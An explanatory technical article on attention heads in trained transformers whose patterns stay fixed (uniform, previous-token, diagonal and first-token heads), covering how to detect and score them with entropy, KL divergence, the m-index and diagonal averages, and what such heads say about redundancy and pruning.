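# Uniform and position-fixed attention heads in trained transformers: how to detect them and what they show about redundancy

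## What attention heads compute and which fixed patterns they fall into

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. At each position in a text, the head takes a weighted average of vectors representing that position and the ones before it, and adds the result to what the model carries forward. The weights normally depend on the words, but researchers have repeatedly found heads in trained models whose weights hardly change from one text to the next. Some spread their weight almost evenly over everything earlier, while others put it on a fixed position, such as the previous token or the first one. Whether such heads show that the models are larger than they need to be depends on what a head does besides setting weights.

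### The decoder-only transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Decoder-only transformers, such as GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, predict each token from the ones before it. They look up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and pass these vectors through a stack of layers (12 in GPT-2 small). Each layer has an attention block, in which several heads run in parallel, followed by a feedforward network.

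Each part reads the vector at a position, computes something and adds the result to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores are converted into probabilities for the next token.

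The feedforward network processes each position separately, while attention heads read the residual stream at the current position and all earlier ones (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). So in "The cat sat down", any information from "cat" in the stream at "sat" came through an attention head.

### What one head computes

At each position, the head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. It uses the queries and keys only to set the attention weights, and it moves the values between positions according to those weights.

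An attention head scores position *j* for position *i* by taking the dot product of the query at *i* with the key at *j* and dividing it by the square root of the vectors' dimension. The dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, while equal scores become equal weights. A causal mask limits *j* to position *i* and earlier, so that a model learning to predict the next token has no access to that token.

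The attention pattern is the grid of all these weights, one row per attending token. Every row sums to one, so a head has no way of putting its weight nowhere. Writing *A* for the pattern and *x* for the residual stream, the output of the head at position *i* is

$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{i,j}\; x_j W_V W_O$$

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses this form, leaving aside a normalisation step before the head reads the stream. The matrix *W_V* produces the value, which is often 64 or 128 numbers long. The output projection *W_O* maps the value back to the width of the residual stream, which ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The outputs of all heads in a layer are added together, so removing a head deletes one term from the sum.

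In the formula, *A* mixes across positions, while *W_V W_O* acts on each vector separately. Elhage and colleagues conclude that where a head takes information from is completely separable from what it takes and how it writes it. Even if *A* is stored once and never recomputed, the head still produces different outputs for different texts, because the *x_j* differ. In an ordinary head, however, *A* is also computed from *x*, through the queries and keys, so changing the words changes both *A* and the *x_j*. A content-independent pattern is the special case in which *A* stays the same when the words change.

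### How position enters the weights

A dot product does not take position into account. Without positional information, a word that occurs three times has three identical embeddings, and a first-layer head computes identical keys from them, so it cannot single out the nearest occurrence. Models therefore need some encoding of position. Vig and Belinkov (2019) describe in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* how GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token embedding at the input.

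Llama 3 and Gemma use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which works inside each head instead. It splits queries and keys into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair rotates at its own speed, from one radian per token for the fastest to about one ten-thousandth of a radian for the slowest in the standard setting. Position affects the dot product of a rotated query and a rotated key only through the difference between their rotations, which depends on the distance between the tokens.

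In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) prove that rotary positional encodings (RoPE) allow a head to learn to attend almost entirely to the previous token or to its own position. By their definition, a head can learn the previous-token pattern if, for any small ε and any fixed maximum length, it can put more than 1 − ε of its weight on position *i* − 1. A head without position encoding can learn neither pattern, and they use a text with repeated tokens as the counterexample. In their RoPE construction for the previous-token pattern, every key is the same vector and every query is that vector rotated back by one token's worth, so the query lines up only with the key one place back. They found heads in the trained Gemma 7B that closely resemble this construction, which relies mostly on the fastest rotations because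 those separate neighbouring tokens best.

Even spreading needs none of this machinery. It is enough for the scores to come out equal, and a query of zero guarantees that.

Many models place a beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) in the first position, before the text. The causal mask prevents BOS from attending to any later token, so its residual stream is the same for every text. A head with all its attention weight on BOS therefore adds the same vector at every position of every text.

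### The fixed patterns written out

For a text of four tokens, the ideal patterns look like this. Rows are the attending tokens, and columns are the tokens that receive the weight.

```
uniform                previous-token    diagonal      first-token

1    0    0    0       1  0  0  0        1  0  0  0    1  0  0  0
1/2  1/2  0    0       1  0  0  0        0  1  0  0    1  0  0  0
1/3  1/3  1/3  0       0  1  0  0        0  0  1  0    1  0  0  0
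1/4  1/4  1/4  1/4     0  0  1  0        0  0  0  1    1  0  0  0
```

The top row of the attention matrix is the same in all four patterns because the first token can attend only to itself. By the head formula, a uniform head outputs the average of all values up to the current token. A previous-token head outputs the previous token's value, a diagonal head outputs a transformed copy of the current token's vector, and a first-token head outputs the first token's value at every position. Previous-token and diagonal heads are both fixed-distance heads, with distances of one and zero. Together with first-token heads, they make up the position-fixed heads.

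Three of the four appear in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), which examines Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with 272 heads. Sok and colleagues plotted attention patterns while the model answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and picked out four typical cases: a first-token head (layer 31, head 1), a diagonal head (layer 33, head 7), a uniform head (layer 2, head 6) and a head they call random (layer 12, head 7), whose weight falls on a few scattered tokens. Uniform heads were mostly in the lower layers. Sok and colleagues report that a large majority of heads were first-token or diagonal but give no counts, so the proportion is an impression. They also observed that heads tended to keep their pattern when the input changed, but left a rigorous check to future work.

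That list has no previous-token heads, but they are common elsewhere. In the first layer of Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found one (head 8) and a diagonal head (head 5), with another diagonal head in the last layer. GPT-2 small has a very clear previous-token head in layer 4, head 11, which Vig and Belinkov identified as the most position-bound of the model's 144 heads. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) lists the same head and two more, in layers 1 and 2. Uniform heads tend to be in the early layers of GPT-2 too, and Vig and Belinkov show one in the first layer that spreads its attention roughly evenly.

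A diagonal attention pattern doesn't show whether a head is idle. Sok and colleagues suggest that a head attending only to its own position is in effect an identity map and contributes nothing new. Barbero and colleagues also note the likeness to a residual connection and wonder whether the pattern is a training "bug". But although the attention matrix *A* is the identity in such a head, the head still multiplies the token's vector by *W_V W_O*, which need not be the identity. Elhage and colleagues had already noticed heads that attend mainly to the current token and whose combined matrix has large negative eigenvalues, so these heads may subtract information that earlier layers wrote.

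Heads do not always keep to one type. One head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token when it is an apostrophe and to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token otherwise, so it would look like a first-token head on text without apostrophes.

### Where the descriptions come from

Much of this vocabulary comes from 2019 studies of models that were not decoder-only. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) studied the encoder of translation models, the half that processes the source sentence, and called a head positional if its largest weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. Pruning 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model lowered its BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, by only 0.15, and the positional heads were among the last removed. A recent review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention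 Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), misreports this result and lists positional heads among the least important. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) switched off heads one at a time in an English–French model. Only 8 of 96 encoder heads made a statistically significant difference, and in four of those cases the translations scored better without the head. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined BERT, a model that sees text in both directions. Four of its 144 heads put more than half their weight on the previous token, and five did so on the next token. The causal mask in decoder-only models rules out attention to the next token. The study also found very broad heads in the lower layers, which gave at most about a tenth of their weight to any single word, and likened their output to a bag of vectors. Vig and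 Belinkov described attention patterns in GPT-2 small, where on average 57% of all attention went to the first token. *On Attention Redundancy* (Bian, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reported that BERT's heads fall into similar clusters of near-duplicates whatever the task, even on strings of random tokens.

### Three senses of redundancy

These studies use "redundant" loosely. Bian and colleagues mean that heads resemble one another, Michel and colleagues that the model does as well without them. For heads with fixed patterns, three claims need separating:

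- Replaceable weights: a stored pattern can stand in for the computed one. This is a claim about *A* alone.
- Removable head: the whole output of the head can go, values included, at little cost to the trained model.
- Surplus capacity: the designers gave the model more heads than the task requires.

A hypothetical head shows how much the first two can differ. Suppose a language consists of two equally common phrases, "ice cream cone" and "face cream jar", and a one-layer model has a single head that always attends only to the previous token. At "cream", the residual stream holds the embedding of "cream", which is the same in both phrases. The head adds the value vector of "ice" in one phrase and of "face" in the other, and the feedforward network can use the sum to produce the right third word.

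If we store the pattern, with rows (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and discard the query and key matrices, every output stays the same. If we delete the head instead, the two phrases become indistinguishable at "cream", and the best prediction gives "cone" and "jar" a probability of one half each. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (roughly, the number of equally likely options it is left with), rises from 1 to 2 on the predicted word.

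*exBERT* (2019), which presents a tool for searching through a model's heads, examines a BERT head that pointed to the following word in 50 cases out of 50. Yet a search through that head, starting from the word "of", brought up other prepositions followed by a possessive. The head therefore had access to what kind of word came next, even though the position it pointed to was fixed.

A head can also be removable even though its pattern is not replaceable. This happens when its weights depend closely on the words but its output projection shrinks the values to almost nothing. Many first-token heads have both a replaceable pattern and a removable output. Ferrando and colleagues describe heads that attend to BOS and write a negligible update, and Sok and colleagues pruned a good number of such heads with little loss of accuracy.

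Whether a head can be removed also depends on what else the model contains. If the ice-cream model had a second previous-token head that did the same job, either one could be removed, but not both. Counting the heads that can be removed individually therefore overstates how many can be removed together. Michel and colleagues found that almost every head seemed dispensable by itself, but when they removed heads cumulatively, starting with the least important, they could remove about 20% from the translation model and 40% from BERT before performance fell sharply.

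Surplus capacity is harder to show than either of the others, because it depends on how a different model would have performed if trained instead. Voita and colleagues compared a pruned model with one trained from scratch at the same size. Their full English–Russian model had 144 heads across its three kinds of attention and scored 29.6 BLEU. Pruned to 26 heads, it scored 28.90. A model trained from scratch with the same 26 heads in the same layers scored 28.41. The difference between these two smaller models is slight, but it recurred at every size they tried, which suggests that heads a trained model can do without may still have been useful during training.

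*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) trains attention on an artificial task with a known number of hidden features, which makes surplus heads easy to count. It finds that heads can be pruned until about one per feature is left. With ten heads and four features, roughly six are spare, but nobody has the corresponding number for English.

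## Detecting heads that spread attention evenly

Sok and colleagues found the uniform head in Gemma-3-4B by looking at plots. This is enough to find an example, but each plot shows one head on one prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. To search a whole model, a researcher records every head's attention pattern on a set of prompts, scores each pattern by how close it is to uniform, and ranks the heads. Small choices, such as prompt length or how to treat the first token, can move a head from one end of the ranking to the other.

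### Collecting the patterns

The prompts should include more than one kind of text, because a head might spread its attention evenly over prose but not over code. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, ran batches of 50 sequences of web text through four models, then repeated the measurements on Wikipedia text and code. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, used 2,000 sequences from Wikipedia. Luo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, illustrate the uniform heads of one model with a single school maths problem. One can check whether there are enough prompts by splitting them in half and seeing if both halves rank the heads the same way.

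Short prompts can make a head look uniform when it isn't. For example, a head that spreads its weight evenly over only the last 64 tokens is indistinguishable from a uniform head on a 64-token prompt. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, cut their texts to random lengths between 10 and 3,000 tokens. This gives variety, but an evenness score averaged over such different lengths is hard to interpret. Separate results for a few fixed lengths are easier to read.

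The researcher should also record whether the prompt starts with BOS, since many heads put much of their attention weight on it. Leaving BOS out doesn't solve the problem. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that the first token can attract this weight even when it isn't BOS, and Sok and colleagues note that models trained with BOS can perform much worse without it.

On a 4,096-token prompt, each head has about 8.4 million attention weights, or 8.6 billion across Llama 3.1 8B. Scoring only a sample of each head's rows keeps this manageable. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) took 128 stretches of about 4,000 tokens and scored 64 evenly spaced rows from the second half of each.

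Each row gets its own score. The average over rows is the head's score for that prompt, and the average over prompts is its overall score. The scores for single prompts are worth keeping too, because they can differ considerably. van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measured how far each head's attention was from uniform while a model answered trivia questions, and trained a simple classifier on those measurements to predict whether the answer was right. With Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one about 84% of the time, which was possible only because the evenness of at least some heads varied between prompts.

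The last step is to compare heads within a layer. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues divide each head's score by the average for its layer, because raw scores can vary widely between layers. But if all the heads in a layer are nearly uniform, none of them stands out in the relative score, so the raw score is useful too.

### Three scores for evenness

The most common score uses entropy, which measures how widely a set of weights is spread. For row *i* of the attention pattern *A*, with *i* visible tokens, the entropy and its normalised form are

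$$H_i = -\sum_{j \le i} A_{i,j} \ln A_{i,j}, \qquad \text{normalised entropy} = \frac{H_i}{\ln i}$$

Entropy is zero when all the weight falls on one token and reaches its maximum, ln *i*, when the weights are equal. Dividing by that maximum gives a score between 0 and 1. Súkeník and colleagues average this score over all rows and call the result the uniformity coefficient. Entropy can also be converted to an effective number of tokens by raising *e* to the entropy in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, so a row with an entropy of 3 nats is about as spread out as an even split over 20 tokens.

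The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. In the uniform row *U*, each of the *i* visible tokens has weight 1/*i*, and the divergence from it simplifies to a difference of two familiar terms:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A_i \,\|\, U_i) = \sum_{j \le i} A_{i,j} \ln \frac{A_{i,j}}{1/i} = \ln i - H_i$$

Van Dijk uses this score. It is zero for a uniform row and grows as the weights concentrate. It ranks rows of the same length in the reverse order of normalised entropy, but this may not hold when rows differ in length.

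Luo and colleagues use ratios instead. Their m-index takes each weight, divides it by the uniform weight or the other way round, whichever gives the larger number, and averages over every entry that the causal mask allows in a prompt of *T* tokens:

$$m = \frac{1}{T(T+1)/2} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \sum_{j \le i} \max\left(\frac{A_{i,j}}{U_{i,j}}, \frac{U_{i,j}}{A_{i,j}}\right)$$

A perfectly uniform head has an m-index of 1, and higher values mean less even attention.

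A row with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 has entropy terms of 0.367, 0.361, 0.322 and 0.230, which add up to 1.28 nats. The maximum for four tokens is ln 4, or 1.386, so the normalised entropy is 0.92 and the KL divergence is 0.106. For the m-index, the uniform weight is 0.25 and the ratios are 1.6, 1.2, 1.25 and 2.5, with a mean of 1.64. By all three scores, the row is fairly even.

The table adds three more rows for comparison.

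| Weights | Entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy | KL from uniform | Mean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.28 | 0.92 | 0.106 | 1.64 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.299, 0.001 | 1.10 | 0.79 | 0.291 | 63.5 |
| 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.799 | 4.60 |

A single weight of 0.001 raises the mean ratio to 63.5, because its ratio is 0.25/0.001 = 250 and the other three add up to 4. By this measure, a row that spreads nearly all its weight over three tokens is much less even than one that puts 85% on a single token. Entropy and KL divergence rank the two rows the other way round, which seems right.

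The problem is that a weight can be at most *i* times the uniform weight but can fall below it by any factor. If a weight rounds to zero, the m-index becomes infinite unless the program sets a minimum. With a minimum of one in a million, one such weight would bring the mean ratio of a four-token row to about 62,500, so the arbitrary minimum would determine the score. The same weight would add only about 0.00001 nats to the entropy. The m-index can still separate a nearly uniform head from one that attends only to neighbouring tokens, because the second has thousands of tiny weights, but it is unreliable for ranking the heads in between.

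### When the scores mislead

The first row of every pattern is always uniform because it has only one visible token. Its normalised entropy is zero divided by zero, which Súkeník and colleagues count as 1. A head that always puts all its weight on one token would therefore score 0.1 on a ten-token prompt, but only 0.002 on a 512-token prompt. The next few rows can't be very uneven as measured by KL divergence, which cannot exceed 0.69 in the second row but can reach 8.3 in row 4,096. Scoring only later rows, as Li and colleagues did, avoids these early-row effects. The m-index is less sensitive to them because longer rows have more entries. In a 100-token prompt, the first ten rows contain about 1% of the entries.

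A score normalised by the logarithm can still depend on length. Suppose a head spreads all its weight evenly over half the visible tokens. Its KL divergence is 0.69 at any length, but its normalised entropy rises from 0.50 with four visible tokens to 0.83 with 64 and 0.92 with 4,096. For the head that attends evenly to the last 64 tokens, normalised entropy falls from 1 at position 64 to 0.60 at position 1,000 and 0.50 at position 4,096.

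Comparing raw entropies across different lengths is even worse. Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, measured attention entropy in four small models as they answered questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Gemma-3-1B had the highest mean, at 2.40, compared with 1.90 for a small DeepSeek model, and they concluded that Gemma scans the context more broadly than the others. But Gemma's answers averaged 133 tokens and DeepSeek's 26. Halfway through an average answer, including the prompt, Gemma had about 85 tokens to attend to and DeepSeek about 29. Dividing each mean by the logarithm of the token count gives roughly 0.54 for Gemma and 0.56 for DeepSeek, so Gemma's lead disappears.

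One remedy is to compare heads over the same number of tokens. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) includes a version of entropy that keeps only the first 256 visible positions and rescales their weights to sum to one. Papamichalis and Ruane do the same with the first 64 tokens. This leaves out much of the pattern, since those 64 tokens held between 48% and 71% of the weight in their models. Another option is to plot entropy against the position of the attending token, as *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) does for each head. A uniform head's entropy should equal ln *i* at position *i*, while that of a head with a limited reach levels off. Some heads in that study stayed below 0.00001 throughout, so practically all their weight was on one token.

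A large weight on the first token can hide an even spread over everything else. Papamichalis and Ruane split the entropy of a row exactly into two parts. If *s* is the weight on the first token and *π* is the rest of the row, rescaled to sum to one, then

$$H = H_b(s) + (1-s)\,H(\pi), \qquad H_b(s) = -s\ln s-(1-s)\ln(1-s)$$

The first term depends only on how much weight the first token takes, and *H*(*π*) describes how the head divides the remainder. In one of their examples, the row (0.95, 0.025, 0.025) has an entropy of 0.233 nats and a normalised entropy of 0.21, although the remainder is split evenly. The row (0.5, 0.4995, 0.0005) has a much higher entropy, 0.697 nats, yet nearly all of its remainder falls on one token.

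In many trained models, the first token takes much of the attention. Among the first 64 tokens, it took 68% of the weight in GPT-2, 84% in Llama-3.2-1B and 86% in Llama-3.2-3B, but only 8% in Pythia-70M, a very small research model. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) gives the mean attention entropy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as 1.21 with the first token and 2.61 without it. The first token can also distort comparisons between training checkpoints. Papamichalis and Ruane found that attention entropy in Pythia-1B fell by 1.6 nats between checkpoints, but the entropy across the remaining tokens changed by only 0.07, so the heads had hardly changed how they divided their attention among those tokens.

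It therefore makes sense to report *s* alongside the normalised entropy of the remainder. A head that puts 95% of its weight on the first token is a first-token head, no matter how evenly it spreads the other 5%. But that 5% could still matter, since Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that first tokens contribute very little to the output despite the attention they receive.

Averaging attention weights across prompts before computing entropy creates the opposite error, making a head look even when it never is. For example, in four prompts of four tokens each, the last row of a head's attention matrix might have 0.7 on one token and 0.1 on each of the others, with the 0.7 at a different position in each prompt. Averaging the weights gives 0.25 everywhere and a normalised entropy of 1, whereas scoring each prompt separately and then averaging gives 0.68. The entropy of an average is never lower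 than the average of the entropies, so averaging first can only make a head look more uniform. The gap between the two numbers also indicates how much the pattern changes with the words.

Averaging over rows or heads can also make focused attention look diffuse. In a previous-token head, each row puts its full weight on a different token, so the average of the rows is spread across the whole prompt. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* averages the weights of all heads in a layer before calculating entropy. That may suit its purpose of scoring tokens, but a layer of sharply focused heads would appear diffuse if the heads attend to different positions.

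### Which layers contain uniform heads

Most of the evidence places uniform heads in the first few layers. Luo and colleagues show heads that spread their weight evenly in the first layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, alongside "local" heads that attend to neighbouring tokens and "scattered" heads that favour certain earlier ones. They say that the first two layers of language models rely primarily on uniform attention, but "primarily" seems too strong, since all three types appear in the same layer in their own examples.

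*ProxyAttn* (2025) describes Llama's first layer as very dense on 8,000-token texts, meaning that many tokens receive a noticeable share of the weight. Adeseye and colleagues found that layer 1 was the most diffuse layer in Llama-3.2-1B and the one whose heads differed most from one another. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues studied 14 Llama, OLMo and Qwen models and mention that heads in early layers tend to be very uniform. They considered using high entropy as a sign that a head is inactive but decided against it because early layers tend to be important.

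There is less evidence for Gemma, and most of it is indirect, apart from the layer 2 head that Sok and colleagues plotted. They found low first-token weights in the early layers of Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, which leaves more weight for other tokens but doesn't show that the heads spread it evenly. In Llama-3.1-8B, first-token weights were already raised in the early layers, so ordinary entropy may miss some heads there that spread the remaining weight evenly.

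Li and colleagues provide the most careful measurements, though on a small model of 124 million parameters that they trained themselves. They selected the 36 of its 144 heads whose patterns varied least between texts. Across three training runs, 21 to 24 of these were in the first four of the 12 layers. The selected heads had a mean normalised entropy of 0.84, against 0.68 for other heads after matching for layer, and put only 0.023% of their weight on the first token, so they had no hidden spike there. Part of the association between stable patterns and high entropy comes from the selection method, because the tiny weights of a diffuse head can vary only slightly in absolute terms. The selected heads also spread their attention broadly but not evenly, giving 19% of their weight to the most recent 64 tokens, while an even spread would have given those tokens between 1.6% and 3.1%.

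How entropy changes across layers also depends on whether the first token is counted. Papamichalis and Ruane compared each layer with the next in nine language models. In 18% to 47% of these comparisons, depending on the model, the full entropy and the entropy of the attention left after removing the first token moved in opposite directions. A chart of full entropy by layer can therefore show attention narrowing when it is spreading more evenly over the other tokens.

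A map of one model's heads may not fit another model. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) plots mean entropy for every head and reports very similar maps for two Qwen3 models of different sizes, which have the same number of layers and heads. The map for LLaMA3.2-1B looks different. Broad attention can also occur in late layers. In BERT's last layer, Clark and colleagues found very broad attention when they measured it only from [CLS], a special token that BERT uses to represent the whole input. Its entropy was 3.89 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens.

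### How the cut-off changes the count

Luo and colleagues rank the heads in each layer by m-index and label the lowest-scoring 10% as uniform. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads per layer, so they label three heads in each of the first two layers. At 30%, the highest share they tried, they would label nine. The method labels the same number of heads in every layer, whether none or all of the layer's heads are close to uniform. They chose 10% because replacing that share of patterns gave the best accuracy on their tests, so the figure doesn't estimate how many uniform heads exist.

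A fixed threshold allows the number of uniform heads to differ between layers, but researchers still have to choose its value. Súkeník and colleagues use a uniformity coefficient of 0.6, roughly the level above which a head's output noticeably increased the similarity between token vectors in their models. That is a low threshold for calling a head uniform. With 512 visible tokens, a head that divides its attention evenly among 42 of them has a normalised entropy of 0.6. To reach 0.9, it would have to divide its attention evenly among about 274.

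They found few heads with very high coefficients, although many heads in GPT2-XL scored above 0.8 on code. A stricter threshold would therefore greatly reduce the count in most of their models. Readers could compare results from different studies if researchers reported the number of heads above 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 at a stated prompt length, both with and without the first token.

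## Detecting heads locked to a fixed distance or to the first token

A position-fixed head puts its weight along a diagonal or the first column of its attention pattern, so the obvious score is the average weight along that line. Choosing a threshold for that score is harder, and many heads split their weight between two or more lines.

### The average slash score

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, call the average along a diagonal the average slash score. For a distance of Δ and a prompt of *N* tokens, it is the mean weight that tokens give to the token Δ places back:

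$$\text{slash}_\Delta = \frac{1}{N-\Delta}\sum_{i=\Delta+1}^{N} A_{i,\,i-\Delta}$$

They then average over prompts. A perfect previous-token head scores 1 at distance one and almost 0 at other distances.

Cheng and colleagues took 500 prompts from LongBench v2, a benchmark of long documents, and cut each to 6,000 tokens. They called a head "slash-dominant" at any distance where it scored at least 0.1. They left out all weights involving positions 1 to 4, because the earliest tokens attract unusually high attention. This exclusion matters little at short distances but a lot at long ones. At distance 5,000 the diagonal has only 1,000 entries, and one of them is token 5,001's weight on the first token. Without the exclusion, a head that attends only to the first token would score 0.001 there, which is the threshold they use for long distances.

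The paper lists 77 of Gemma-7B's 448 heads at distance zero, 39 at distance one, six at two, two at three and one at four. Diagonal heads are especially common in the last layer, where they make up 12 of the 16 heads in Gemma-7B and 18 of the 32 in Llama3-8B-Instruct.

Most of these heads aren't strictly locked to their distance. Of Gemma's 39 heads at distance one, the highest-scoring head gives the previous token 90% of its attention weight, but the next highest gives it only 36%. The highest-scoring head is head 7 of the first layer, counting from zero, and is probably the one Barbero and colleagues numbered 8. At distance two, no head in any of the three models measured scores above 0.31.

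A threshold of 0.1 also lets in heads that attend to recent text in general. A head that spreads its weight evenly over the last ten tokens scores 0.1 at every distance from zero to nine. One first-layer head in Gemma-7B appears in the lists for distances one, two, three and four, with scores of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 at distances two, three and four, so it probably attends to a short window of tokens. A researcher who wants heads that put most of their weight on one place needs a threshold of 0.5 and should also check each head's scores at neighbouring distances.

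### The first-token score

For first-token heads, the corresponding score is the average of the first column:

$$\text{first} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{i,1}$$

Sok and colleagues compute this for each head and also average it over all the heads in a layer. The layer average is harder to interpret, since an average of 0.5 could come from heads that all score 0.5 or from an equal mix of heads that score 1 and 0.

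*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) counts heads that score above 0.3, a threshold taken from earlier work by Gu and colleagues. Súkeník and colleagues require the first token to receive at least 40% of a head's total attention, which is the same as a score of at least 0.4 because each row of attention weights sums to one.

Either threshold classifies nearly all the heads in some models as first-token heads. On 64-token Wikipedia texts that began with BOS, Kiya and colleagues found that 93% of heads in Llama-2-7B and 98% in Mistral-7B were first-token heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, Súkeník and colleagues found that only 0.6% of heads put at least 40% of their attention weight on the current token, but these were more than a tenth of the heads that were not first-token heads. First-token heads must therefore make up over 94% of the model's heads.

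The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a relative criterion instead, under which a token is a sink if it receives far more total attention than the average token, for example 1,000 times as much. If the total is a plain sum over the rows of one head's pattern, the average is exactly one, because each row sums to one and there are as many rows as tokens. A token's total then cannot exceed 1,000 on a prompt of 1,000 tokens or fewer, even if every row puts all its weight on that token. On a prompt of 6,000 tokens, an average weight of 0.17 per row is enough.

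A head with a high first-token score may be following either the first position or the BOS token that usually occupies it. Kiya and colleagues tested this by removing BOS. The share of first-token heads stayed at 93% in Llama-2-7B but fell from 98% to 3% in Mistral-7B. When they instead swapped BOS with the token at position 16, 64% of Mistral's heads gave position 16 more than 0.3 of their attention weight, and only 17% gave that much to position 1. Most of Mistral's apparent first-token heads therefore follow BOS, so a study that omits BOS will count far fewer first-token heads in that model.

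The score also misses heads that put their weight on other tokens with little meaning, such as punctuation. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) suggests searching for tokens that combine high attention weight with a small value vector. This finds where attention has little effect on the output, but it doesn't test whether the pattern is fixed. Some newer models also have a learned sink parameter, an extra entry in the softmax that takes up weight without belonging to any token. DeepSeek-V4 has one, but its first token can still receive substantial attention, so the two weights need to be added together.

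### What a uniform head would score

Any threshold needs comparing with the score that a head would get without favouring any position. Averaging the uniform weights of 1/*i* along a diagonal gives

$$\text{chance}_\Delta = \frac{H_N - H_\Delta}{N-\Delta}, \qquad H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$$

For the first token, chance is *H_N*/*N*, the same as at distance zero.

| Prompt length | Chance, first token | Chance, distance one |
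|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.090 | 0.071 |
| 256 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 0.0075 | 0.0065 |
| 6,000 | 0.0015 | 0.0014 |

At distance one, a threshold of 0.1 is about 70 times chance on 6,000 tokens but only 1.4 times chance on 50, and a uniform head passes it on prompts of 31 tokens or fewer. Leaving out the first four positions lowers chance to about 0.05 on 50 tokens, but passing the threshold is still weak evidence at that length. A first-token threshold of 0.3 is more reliable, since a uniform head passes it only on prompts of nine tokens or fewer. Kiya and colleagues warn about this problem and give the example of a 0.2 threshold on 16-token sequences, which a uniform head would pass.

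The same check weakens the evidence for heads locked to very long distances. Cheng and colleagues searched distances from 500 to 5,000 in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found scores near 0.001, which they describe as five times the uniform level of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. That level applies only to row 5,000. The diagonal also runs through earlier rows, where uniform weights are larger. At distance 1,000, a uniform head would score about 0.0004, so a score of 0.001 is less than three times the uniform level.

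Some scores are well above that. Layer 6, head 2 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 0.0075 at distance 2,294, which is about 29 times chance but less than 1% of the head's weight. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, one first-layer head passes the threshold at 46 distances between 563 and 3,574. Its highest score is 0.0013, so together these distances hold at most about 6% of its weight. The peaks at these distances may be real, but nearly all of both heads' attention goes to other distances.

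At short distances, the uniform level is too low a threshold, because many kinds of heads favour nearby tokens. Cheng and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.001 would classify almost every head as slash-dominant at distances below ten. At these distances, it is fairer to compare a head's score with its scores at the distances on either side.

### Why the largest diagonal is too loose a rule

To avoid choosing a threshold, one can average each diagonal of a head's attention matrix and name the head after the diagonal with the highest average. In GPT-2 small, this method labels 69 of the 144 heads as previous-token heads, though only a handful clearly behave that way.

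The rule is too loose because the largest diagonal can be tiny. Suppose a head spreads its weight evenly over all tokens before the current one. Its largest diagonal is at distance one, but on a 1,000-token prompt that diagonal has an average weight of just 0.0075. Some of GPT-2 small's early previous-token heads get their pattern partly from avoiding the current token in this way. A head with 95% of its weight on the first token and 2% on the previous one would also be labeled a previous-token head once the first column is left out.

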